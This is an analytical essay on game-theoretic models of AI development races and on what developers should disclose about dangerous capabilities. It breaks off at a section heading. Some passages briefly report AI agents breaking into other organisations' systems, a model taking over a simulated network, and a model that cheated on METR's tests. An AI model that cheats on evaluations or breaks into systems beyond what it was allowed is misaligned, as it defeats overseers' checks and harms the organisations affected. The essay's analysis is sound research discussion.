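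Suppose the firms believe the hazard is 0.4 and are racing. If research shows that it is 0.9, they could switch to pacing, but only if each expects the other to switch too. If research shows that it is 1.2, a leader has a reason to slow down whatever its rival does. So without some agreement between the firms, research has to reveal a very high hazard before it slows them down.

Firms that don't know the hazard may race or pace, depending on what they think it could be. If it is equally likely to be 0.4 or 1.2, racing forever is worth about 0.365 on average, less than the 0.4 from pacing, so uninformed firms can pace. Learning the hazard would start a race half the time, when it turned out to be 0.4. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, racing is worth about 0.406 on average, so uninformed firms race, and learning that it is 0.8 would make pacing possible. This comparison is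 rough because it ignores what firms could learn by racing for a while and surviving. But it resembles the single developer's decision, in which a test does harm if the developer would otherwise have held back and does good if it would otherwise have launched.

The firms also need to learn where the threshold is before they are far past it. If they are level with each other and above it, they would have to pause until safety catches up, while their profits don't grow and the danger continues. With a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that the firms would pause only if the wait was shorter than about 0.12 years. Since safety advances at half speed, two firms that had raced past the threshold for longer than that would keep racing even after learning where it was. A hazard of 1.2 raises the limit to about 0.19 years, but no constant hazard raises it above about 0.34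 years, because a higher hazard also makes the wait more dangerous.

In the model, firms can't withdraw systems they have already deployed. Real developers could restrict or switch off a dangerous system, which would make a late discovery more useful.

### When the size of the catastrophe makes no difference

Tan's model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) is much bleaker, because a larger catastrophe doesn't deter anyone from launching.

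Two players, which could be countries or companies, are racing to deploy an AI that outperforms people at all cognitive tasks. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *p* the system is safe and the first player wins a prize *V*. Otherwise a catastrophe costs both players *D*, whichever of them caused it. If the second player gets no share of the prize, their expected payoffs are

First player: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

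Second player: −(1 − *p*)*D*

A player prefers to go first if the first payoff is larger than the second. The expected loss from a catastrophe appears in both payoffs, so it cancels, and the player goes first whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*p*, however large *D* is.

Suppose *p* is 80%, *I* is 10 and *D* is 100. A player will try to go first if the prize is worth more than 12.5. With a prize of 30, it expects to lose 6 by going first (24 − 20 − 10) and 20 by going second, so it deploys the system even though it expects to end up worse off. Deploying first has a positive expected payoff only if the prize is worth more than 37.5. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds, here 12.5 to 37.5, the *suicide region*.

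If *D* rises to 1,000, the upper end of the region moves to 262.5 and the lower end stays at 12.5. The players are no more eager to deploy than before, but they will now deploy in many more cases where they expect to lose by deploying.

Tan and Fudenberg and Koh disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens when a player waits. In Tan's comparison, the second player loses 20 because the other player deploys at the same time with the same chance of catastrophe, so waiting makes nobody safer. The comparison leaves out the case where neither player deploys, which would give both zero, a better result than −6. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down leaves the frontier lower than it would otherwise have been, and its rival can see this and slow down too.

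Tan's comparison with a nuclear standoff shows how much this matters. A country in that standoff can keep the peace and avoid catastrophe by waiting, so its payoff from waiting is roughly zero. The prize that would justify attacking first is then (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*, which rises from 37.5 when *D* is 100 to 262.5 when *D* is 1,000, so a worse potential catastrophe is a stronger deterrent.

The size of the catastrophe, *D*, also matters in Tan's AI race if one player thinks it is safer than the other. A player that believes its own system is 80% safe and its rival's only 75% will deploy for any prize above 6.25, half the usual figure. Going first seems to reduce the danger, so this player becomes more eager to deploy as *D* rises. Tan doesn't draw out the reverse case, but by the same formula, a player that thinks its own system is 75% safe and its rival's 80% would need a prize of 20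 instead of 13.3, and would become more cautious as *D* rises.

*Preemption*, or launching first because a rival is about to, is a real possibility when the rival has a finished system and won't wait. Tan's assumption is reasonable in that situation, but much less so when both firms still have months of development ahead, because each has time to see what the other does and respond.

Tan also predicts that limited disasters won't slow the race, because they leave the prize for winning intact. OpenAI's pauses after the breaches of 2026 are weak evidence against this, since they lasted weeks and the race then resumed. Tan's proposed remedies change what the players stand to gain or lose. One requires the first player to post a deposit, which it forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification. Another guarantees the second player a share of the prize. In the example with *D*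 at 100, a guaranteed share of 40% would stop the players from deploying before deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together.

### How much one developer's restraint achieves

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also studies a race with a shared catastrophe, this time between two states, but finds that the prospect of a severe enough catastrophe does deter racing. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing raises a state's own safety to the maximum. A state's choice therefore affects the danger, so the harm from a catastrophe doesn't cancel out when the state compares racing with pausing.

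When that cost is low compared with the prize, both states race. When it is very high, both pause. In between, the states can face a coordination problem, in which each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. It can also happen that the leading state pauses while the one behind races, because it sees a chance to overtake. Among Fudenberg and Koh's pacing firms, the one behind also races, and always does so to catch up, but it stays below the frontier and creates no extra danger while it does. In the moratorium model, however, the state behind might win with an unsafe system.

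Real AI races probably lie between a model in which waiting achieves nothing and one in which a rival waits too. In Gan's shared-hazard model, each laboratory adds to the danger, so one laboratory slowing down helps, but its rivals slow only part of the way. Three racing laboratories complete an illustrative takeoff, from automated programming to AI that surpasses human scientists, in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power they use for research stretches this to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less. Adding more laboratories also makes each one race harder relative to what would be best for them jointly, which is a reason to be cautious about conclusions from two-firm models.

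### Ten students and a danger threshold

No experiment has put real AI companies in this position, but researchers have run good experiments on groups facing a shared danger threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. They had climate change in mind but didn't tell the students.

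Each student got €11 to keep or spend on poker chips for the group. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip anyone bought paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Each student also had €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so nobody would end the game in debt.

Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but nobody had to keep to them. The students then bought their chips without knowing what the others were buying. Ten groups played each of four versions of the game.

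| Chips needed | Loss if the group falls short | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Where the table gives a range, a spinning wheel picked the number after the students had bought their chips, with every value equally likely. Groups did no worse when the size of the loss was uncertain, but they did much worse when the threshold was uncertain. Of the 20 groups that faced an uncertain threshold, 16 bought so few chips that they had no chance of avoiding the loss. The other four each had a chance of between 7% and 20%, but none of them avoided it.

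### Why a known threshold helps

Without a threshold, this is an ordinary free-rider problem. A cheap chip costs its buyer €0.10 and earns the buyer only €0.05, although the ten members together gain €0.50. Each member would therefore like to buy no chips while the others buy them.

A known threshold of 150 chips changes this. Suppose each of the other nine students buys 15 chips, for a total of 135. The tenth can bring the total to 150 by buying 15 chips for €6. If he buys none, he saves €6 but loses €15, plus €0.75 from the missing chips, so cheating leaves him €9.75 worse off. Buying one chip too few would save him €1 and cost him €15. If the others buy nothing, he can't reach 150 alone and should buy nothing too. The group now has a coordination problem. Each member wants to do his part if he expects the others to do theirs, and talking in advance can create that expectation. In the theory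 behind the experiments, Barrett describes nature herself as enforcing the agreement.

If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the group should buy 200 chips, or 20 each, to be sure of safety. But each chip in this range now lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer. With the usual €0.05, he gets back €0.20 for a chip that costs €1, so he does better buying only the ten cheap ones. If everyone does this, the total falls to 100 and disaster is certain, and then even the cheap chips aren't worth buying.

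The students didn't follow this logic all the way, but when the threshold was uncertain, they most often bought either ten chips or none. When the threshold was known, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when it was uncertain, 82% bought fewer than they had pledged in the version with a fixed loss, and 75% did in the other version. Many had used their proposals mainly to encourage the others to buy more.

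An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites an experiment in which groups cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when there was no threshold.

### How precise the estimate has to be

The calculation also shows how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range *w* chips wide, each chip lowers the expected loss by €15/*w*. An expensive chip is worth buying if

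15/*w* + 0.05 ≥ 1

which means that *w* can be at most 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this prediction two years later. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, report results for 500 students in five versions of the same game, all with an average threshold of 150.

| Threshold | Width of the range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
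|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. With a range of 20 or 30, every group suffered the loss. The results in the first and last rows match those of the 2012 experiment, so they probably come from the same students. The 2014 study should therefore count more as an extension than as an independent confirmation.

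In threshold research, a small improvement in knowledge may achieve much more than a large one. Narrowing the possible range for the threshold from 100 chips to 20 made students more honest and more generous but didn't save any group. Narrowing it from 20 to 10 gave every group a chance. Barrett and Dannenberg warn that early warning signals may not reduce the uncertainty enough and may come too late to act on.

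The dividing line also depends on how much each player would lose. If each student stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the group could cooperate even if the threshold could lie anywhere in a range almost 158 chips wide. If each bore only €1.50 of the loss, the range could be no wider than about 1.6 chips. Firms could therefore cooperate on a fairly rough estimate if the catastrophe would destroy them, but they would need a much more precise one if most of the harm fell on other people.

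### From students to AI companies

The students weren't competing with each other. A student who bought fewer chips than he had promised saved a little money but didn't take the others' customers, and when the threshold was known, he usually hurt himself. An AI company that breaks an agreement may gain a permanent lead. This difference is probably why students could cooperate without seeing each other's purchases as they made them, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms often need to see each other's progress.

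The students' chips also counted toward a group total, so generous students could make up for a selfish one. An AI company can't cancel out a rival's dangerous launch by being extra careful. Even in the experiment, both groups that missed the known threshold did so because a single member bought far fewer chips than pledged. On the other hand, there are only a few frontier developers, and they deal with each other repeatedly, so trust should be easier to build among them than among ten anonymous students.

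In the experiments, missing the threshold by any amount also brings the full loss. A group that buys 149 chips when it needs 150 loses €15 for certain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, crossing the threshold may raise the hazard only slightly at first, and firms that know exactly where the threshold is will cross it if the effective hazard is low. To judge whether rivals will stay below a threshold, researchers need to know both where the danger begins and how quickly it rises from there. AI companies would also have to keep agreeing on where the threshold is as it moves.

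The experiments may also be too pessimistic about uncertainty, because the students bought their chips once and at the same time. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that don't know where disaster will strike but know the hazard of going further. A firm that stops can't restart, its rival sees at once that it has stopped, and the danger ends when both have stopped. Both firms therefore stop by the time the hazard reaches the rate at which another step would raise a firm's profits if its rival stood still. For example, a firm might continue if another month would raise its profits by 3% and carried a 2% chance of ruin, but not once that chance reached 3%. Each firm can safely stop at that point because it knows the other will see it stop and prefer to stop too.

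This requires each firm to believe that the other is rational. If a firm thinks its rival may never stop, stopping first could mean losing the lead. In a version of the model where firms have such doubts and learn of each other's stops only after a delay, they race until disaster strikes if trust is low enough, even though each would have preferred to stop if the other did.

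## What competing developers do when they know each other's capabilities

When AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network, it warned everyone about what AI could now do to weakly defended networks, but it also told OpenAI how far Anthropic had got. Most published tests of dangerous capabilities do both, because measuring those capabilities also measures the developer's progress.

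A developer that learns where danger begins may slow down to stay clear of it, but if it also learns that it is only a few weeks behind a rival, it may cut its safety work to catch up. Researchers therefore use separate models to study the effect of knowing a rival's position and the effect of knowing the danger.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known paper on this question, concludes that a race to build the first powerful AI gets more dangerous as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

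In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's skill at building AI, *c*, is a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

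A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. When *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

*µ* measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If *µ* is 0.4, even the least able team can win by doing this, as long as its rivals are careful, but if *µ* is 10, it usually can't.

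Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose. With two teams, the reasoning is fairly short.

Suppose neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. Both then choose the same *s*. A team that lowers *s* by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, which is *es*, so the team gains *εes*/*µ*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(2*e*).

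If each team knows only its own capability, more capable teams take more care because they are more likely to win anyway. Suppose both teams set their safety level to *s* = *kc*, where *c* is a team's capability and *k* is some fraction, so that a team's score is (1 − *k*)*c*. Lowering *s* by *ε* then raises the score as much as an extra *ε*/(1 − *k*) of capability would, which increases the chance of winning by *ε*/((1 − *k*)*µ*). Winning is worth *ekc* more than losing. But lowering *s* also reduces the team's expected payoff by *ε* times *c*/*µ*, its chance of winning anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when *k* = 1/(1 + *e*), so each team chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1.

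If both teams know both capabilities, only the leader's capability advantage, Δ, matters. The team behind can overtake by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Its payoff is then about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. Overtaking isn't worth it as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*.

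Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the chance of disaster. The table has the general formulas for *n* teams, where *K* = *en* − *e* + 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| No capabilities | 1 − *µ*/(*en*) if *µ* < *en*, otherwise 0 |
| Its own capability | 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)*K*) if *µ* < *K*, otherwise *K*<sup>*n*</sup>/((*n* + 1)*µ*<sup>*n*</sup>) |
| Every team's capability | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if *µ* < *e*, otherwise 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*µ* − *e*)<sup>*n*+1</sup>/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*<sup>*n*</sup>) |

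### Two races with different answers

Consider two bitter rivals in a race where ability matters a lot, and two milder rivals in a race where it matters little.

| What each team knows | *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0 | 0.60 |
| Its own capability | 1/3 | 0.82 |
| Both capabilities | 5/12 (about 0.42) | 0.73 |

With bitter rivals, publishing everyone's capabilities raises the chance of disaster from 1/3 to 5/12. It makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer, and close races are common enough here for the harm to outweigh the benefit. If the capabilities are 1.2 and 1.0, a leader that doesn't know its rival's capability chooses a safety level of 0.6. A leader that does know its advantage is only 0.2 lowers its safety to 0.2, which doubles the chance of disaster from 40% to 80%. If the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.4, the uninformed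 leader runs a 10% risk in case its rival is close behind, while the informed leader knows it is far enough ahead to be completely safe.

With the milder rivals, publishing capabilities lowers the risk from 0.82 to 0.73. A team that knows it is behind has less reason to gamble because it minds losing less, and the leader can take more care without being overtaken. When capabilities are secret, each team has to guard against a rival that might be just behind. By the same formulas, publication remains safer at this level of enmity until *µ* reaches about 1.67.

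In both races, most of the extra risk comes from a team learning its own capability, which a company can do by testing its own model, even if it publishes nothing. The analysis leaves out a benefit of testing, so this result alone doesn't show that companies shouldn't test. A real test can reveal that a system is more dangerous than its developer thought, but the analysis assumes that the chance of disaster depends only on precautions and that every team knows exactly how safe its choice is.

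The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With five bitter rivals instead of two, and *µ* still at 2, the chance of disaster is 60% if no team knows any team's capabilities and about 67% in each of the other two situations.

### When the better-placed team can lose

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins, so even a small advantage decides the outcome. Two teams that know they are evenly matched therefore end up taking no precautions.

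Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. A team that leads by *L* in score wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*mL*))

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. At *m* = 0 every race is a coin toss. As *m* grows, the team with the higher score becomes more and more certain to win, and in the limit this is the 2013 model.

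Luck makes cutting corners on safety less attractive. When two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) know they are equally capable, a team that lowers *s* by *ε* raises its chance of winning by *mε*/4. A win is worth *s*, so the team gains *mεs*/4, but it still loses *ε*/2 from the reduced safety. The best safety level is therefore 2/*m*, or complete safety if *m* is 2 or less.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Chance of disaster when the teams know they are level |
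|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0 |
| 4 | 60% | 50% |
| 6 | 65% | 67% |
| 20 | 88% | 90% |
| No luck (the 2013 model) | 100% | 100% |

In less decisive races, publishing capabilities no longer sets off desperate competition between equals, and it still reassures teams that turn out to be far apart. Secrecy remains dangerous because a weak team that can't see its rival's capabilities assumes it is probably behind, cuts corners, and sometimes wins by luck. This is why Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publishing capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only in highly decisive races. In 2026, Roussel and colleagues repeated the 2013 warning without this qualification.

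In one of the paper's examples, *µ* is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. The 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are private or public. With luck added, publishing capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private if decisiveness is above about 6, and safer if it is below. "Highly decisive" may be a little strong for that threshold, because luck still matters a good deal at 6, where a developer with a lead of 0.1 wins only about two races in three. As in the 2013 model, the risk is never higher when developers don't know even their own capabilities than when they do.

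Emery-Xu and colleagues support their account with historical cases, which are suggestive at best. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and America rushed to build its own. By 1961 America had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Secrecy may have made this race worse, but most of the build-up came after the mistake had been corrected, since America had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

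### When the loser can also cause the disaster

In the 2013 model only the winner's precautions matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's count, since a team that is behind may run dangerous tests of its own. The overall safety level is then

*γs*<sub>winner</sub> + (1 − *γ*)*s*<sub>loser</sub>

with *γ* between 0.5 and 1. At 1 only the winner matters, and at 0.5 both matter equally.

Each team now gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. For the bitter rivals with *µ* = 2 and no luck, the race was safe when neither team knew any capabilities. If both teams' precautions count equally, the paper's formula gives a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster rises from 0 to 50%. When enmity is below 1, weak teams partly offset this by taking more care, because their precautions now count even if they lose. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the overall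 risk still rises.

This version is closer to what happened in 2026. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all broke into other organisations' systems, and these accidents happened before any one company had won.

### When a laggard deploys early

In both models, the teams choose their precautions once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states instead decide repeatedly whether to deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each can see how much the other knows. The state that is behind can wait and hope to catch up, or deploy what it has and risk a disaster that harms both.

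A simplified version of the laggard's decision shows what matters. Suppose that it will certainly lose if it waits, which costs it *e*, while a disaster costs it 1 and a win costs nothing. If it deploys now, it wins with probability *w* and causes a disaster with probability *d*. Otherwise it loses anyway. Deploying is the better choice if

*e* > *d* / (*w* + *d*)

If *d* is 10%, a laggard with a 30% chance of winning will deploy when its enmity is above 0.25. If its chance of winning is only 5%, its enmity has to be above 0.67. The most dangerous laggard is therefore one that hates losing and is close enough to have a realistic chance of winning, while one that is far behind tends to hold back.

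In the full model, the leader may also deploy early, to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, it can get the same performance with a technology it understands better, so the danger can fall. Stafford and colleagues find that an even race can therefore be safer than an unequal one, while in the 2013 model a known tie is the worst position. The results differ largely because, in the 2013 model, a team that is level with its rival can't delay deployment to improve its technology.

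Besides revealing who is ahead, a published test may help a distant rival become capable, and therefore more dangerous, if it explains which tools and prompts brought out a model's abilities. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a deliberate exchange in which the leader shares technical discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology. When the rewards of leading are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two falls within certain sizes.

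### How decisive a lead in AI is now

Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is, but competition between products doesn't look very decisive. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated attack within about a month of Mythos Preview, and both companies kept releasing models. A developer that skips some precautions to launch three weeks earlier gets three extra weeks of sales, and its rivals can still overtake it.

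The race could become much more decisive if AI takes over most AI research, because a small lead might grow instead of disappearing. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest looking at how confident the competitors are of fast progress, and use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on all sides were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were confident that a bomb could be built soon and put much more effort into speed.

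By that measure, AI development is becoming more dangerous. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues could still cite experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. In November 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, and several companies now plan for AI systems that do much of their research. Publishing capabilities may therefore be fairly safe for now but less safe later, when two companies could learn from a result that they are tied near the end of the race.

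### What rivals already know

Every frontier company now has some knowledge of its own capabilities because it tests its models constantly, although poor elicitation can still give misleading results. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to having no such knowledge, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

Competing developers know a lot about each other's capabilities. Anyone can buy access to a rival's released model and test it, and AISI, METR and Epoch AI publish comparisons. Another result about a released model therefore adds little to what developers already know.

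In practice, developers have roughly public information about each other's last generation of models but not about the next. A company may know that its rival's public model is slightly worse than its own and have no idea what the rival is training. In the theoretical model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms may stop pacing if they can hide unreleased models for long enough. Test results for unreleased models are the most likely to change what a rival does, for better or worse.

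### Whether safety costs speed

In all of these models, precautions slow a team down or weaken its technology. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise assume that companies must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that a larger share goes to speed when an industry's resources are split among more companies.

Some precautions, including OpenAI's new monitoring and Anthropic's training delay, do make a company lose ground to its rivals. Other safety work, such as making agents more honest, also improves the product and may help a company gain on them.

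In a summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that leading AI laboratories regularly published their capabilities and still invested heavily in safety, which the 2013 model doesn't predict. They attribute this to the role of luck in the race. It could equally be that much of the safety work required little sacrifice, or that the laboratories minded losing less than the bitter rivals in the model do.

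### Seeing a rival hold back

The most doubtful assumption in the 2013 model, and in Emery-Xu and colleagues' revision, is that the teams choose once and can't respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Racing to Ruin* that this leaves out any chance to coordinate over time. They quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. A company that would pause if its rivals did needs to see what they are doing before it can safely stop.

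Some evidence suggests that people respond to what they see their competitors do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 participants played in pairs and could see each other's progress and previous choices. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so, and more likely to switch to safe development after their opponent had played safe. The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development is much weaker. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance, and the effect was statistically significant only when they accounted for each player's first choice.

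Players could see each other in every version of the experiment, so it can't show whether visibility made the race safer overall. But if companies copy each other much as the players did, the effect of publishing a test result will depend partly on what else rivals can see. A rival that sees a strong result but nothing about safeguards may assume that the developer is racing. If it can also see that the developer has delayed its launch, it has a reason to delay its own.

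## What to disclose about dangerous capabilities, and to whom

The public version of METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic's pace of progress gave the conclusion but left out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Any developer with an alarming test result can similarly choose to publish everything, publish nothing, or give different details to different people.

### Five kinds of information

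Suppose a company's new model can guide a novice through the hardest steps of making a virus. The company could announce only that the model has reached the threshold in the company's policy. It could also publish the model's score, or the test with its tasks and marking rules. It could describe its elicitation method, including the prompts, tools and extra training that brought out the model's best performance. Or it could explain how the model gained the ability, for example from a particular set of training data.

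| What the company discloses | What a regulator gains | What a rival gains | What a misuser gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reached a policy threshold | A reason to check the safeguards | Proof that this level is possible, and a reason to test its own models | The name of a model worth attacking |
| The score | How far past the threshold the model is | How far ahead or behind it is | A way to compare models |
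| The test | A way to judge and repeat the measurement | A ready-made test, and a target to train towards | Possibly a list of the steps that matter most |
| The elicitation method | A way to spot a false pass | Ways to get more out of its own models | Ways to get more out of any model it can use |
| How the model gained the ability | Some idea of which models will have it next | A shortcut to the same ability | A way to add the ability to a model it has downloaded |

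The elicitation method is the hardest of these to decide about. A regulator needs it to interpret a low score, since a model tested with a small token limit can score far below its ability. But the same details could help a rival or a criminal. A company can partly avoid the problem by publishing how hard its testers tried, including the token limit and the number of attempts, while giving the prompts and tools only to the regulator.

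Publishing a test can also ruin it. If later models are trained on its questions and answers, they may do well only because they have memorized the answers. Testers can publish a few sample tasks and keep the rest private.

How much to publish also depends on the field. Details of a software flaw help attackers, but they also help the software's owner, who may be able to fix it within days. A society can't protect itself against a new virus nearly that fast, so the case for keeping biological details among a few people is much stronger.

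### Christiano's case for publishing

Paul Christiano, who helped to start the evaluation team that became METR, wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* in 2023 after the team asked him to set out his views publicly. The team had just described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without including transcripts or details of the agents it had built, and Christiano thought it should eventually share much more. He favored publishing tasks, results and detailed accounts of what models do well and badly, along with small improvements in agent design if they were hard to separate from the results. He was thinking mostly about AI systems escaping human control, so he wasn't arguing for publishing advice on viruses.

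Christiano expected developers to take too few precautions if they underestimated their own systems, for example by wrongly assuming that a model couldn't tell a test from real use. He also thought that evidence of dangerous capabilities would strongly influence how governments respond, unless a major accident did so first. He guessed that realistic improvements in public understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

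Publication can also do harm by attracting investment and showing researchers what to work on. Christiano thought this harm was fairly small, because the people pushing AI forward already knew roughly what their models could do and were working about as fast as they could. He therefore expected publication to inform mostly outsiders.

He also argued that speeding up AI progress now partly slows it later, because companies use up the easy improvements sooner. If publication brings advanced AI one day closer now, the later slowdown perhaps adds back half a day. He guessed that a day of safety research is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, so the half-day gained makes up for the day lost (0.5 × 2 = 1). He expected the extra time to be worth even more for policy. He considered any slowdown from zero to 0.9 of a day reasonable, and if it were only a fifth of a day, publication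 would look like a net loss for safety research.

Overall, he made what he called a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing this information were five to ten times the costs.

Some of this argument is weaker in December 2026. It depends on time in 2023 being less valuable than time when AI is powerful, and that later period may already have started, so publication that speeds up AI now could use up the time Christiano wanted to save. He was also fairly relaxed about faster progress on agents, partly because he thought they might become as useful as people before they seriously began to game their objectives. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested.

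His point about who learns from publication has held up better. Developers now use internal models that outsiders can't buy or test, so the public depends even more on what developers disclose.

### Bostrom's case for caution

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) argues that openness could make the end of an AI race more dangerous by narrowing the leader's margin. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, more of them will be near the front. Suppose the leader has a working system and needs another six months to make it controllable. In a close race, it can't take those six months, or add a safeguard that makes its system much slower, without giving up the lead, possibly to a less careful company.

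A larger group of competitors is more likely to include one willing to go ahead without safeguards. If each independently has a 10% chance of being willing, the chance that at least one is willing is 27% with three competitors and 65% with ten.

This argument is mostly about publishing code and scientific methods, the last row of the table. Bostrom thinks openness about capabilities has mixed effects. It helps governments and the public prepare, but it makes the race worse in some models, including the one in his 2013 paper with Armstrong and Shulman. He mentions that a developer could direct its disclosures to the audiences most likely to use them well. He also thinks companies can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get more objective feedback about what a system can do. Outsiders would therefore be most useful for checking claims about safety.

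News of a capability can draw in competitors even without technical details. Suppose a rival thinks a project costing 10 has a 20% chance of producing a system worth 30. It expects to lose 4, so it doesn't try. Then another company announces that it has built such a system. The rival still doesn't know how to build one, but it now puts its own chance of success at 60%. It expects to gain 8, so it starts the project.

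Christiano and Bostrom disagree less than this comparison suggests. Both see benefits in telling outsiders what AI can do, and neither gives a good reason to publish a dangerous training method during a close race. They would probably disagree about sharing an elicitation method that also makes agents more useful, which Christiano was willing to do.

### Raising the alarm for everyone

If a company discloses a dangerous capability and then pauses development, it may lose its lead. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that all frontier developers stop certain research and development whenever one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability. They would resume only after somebody had analysed the capability and adequate precautions were in place. The company that disclosed the capability wouldn't fall behind, because its rivals would have stopped too.

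Rivals only need to know that a model reached an agreed threshold and to believe the result; they don't need the prompts or the training method. They also need some protection against false alarms, because a company that is behind could claim to have found a dangerous capability to stop the leader. An outside evaluator that both companies trust could check the result without sharing the details.

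### How rivals have responded to disclosures

Companies have responded most clearly to each other's disclosures about accidents and safety plans. Nine days after OpenAI's announcement about the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic disclosed the break-ins it had found in a review of its own test runs. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look harder, and the review found problems that Anthropic could then fix. In September, OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company after Anthropic had promised the same.

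The lead sponsors of three state measures also responded to the summer's accidents, calling the reports "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

It is much harder to tell whether capability scores have changed how fast companies develop or launch models. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated attack too soon after Mythos Preview did for OpenAI to have developed the model in response, though Anthropic's announcement could have affected when OpenAI launched it. Companies also have little reason to admit that a rival's score made them hurry, but they will probably want people to know if it made them more careful. The public record may therefore make disclosure look safer than it is.

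Rivals can also share results directly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's released models, and both published the results. This gave each company an evaluation by people who had no reason to flatter it. The exchange probably didn't make the race much closer, because either company could already have tested the other's public models.

### Why a duty to publish can reduce testing

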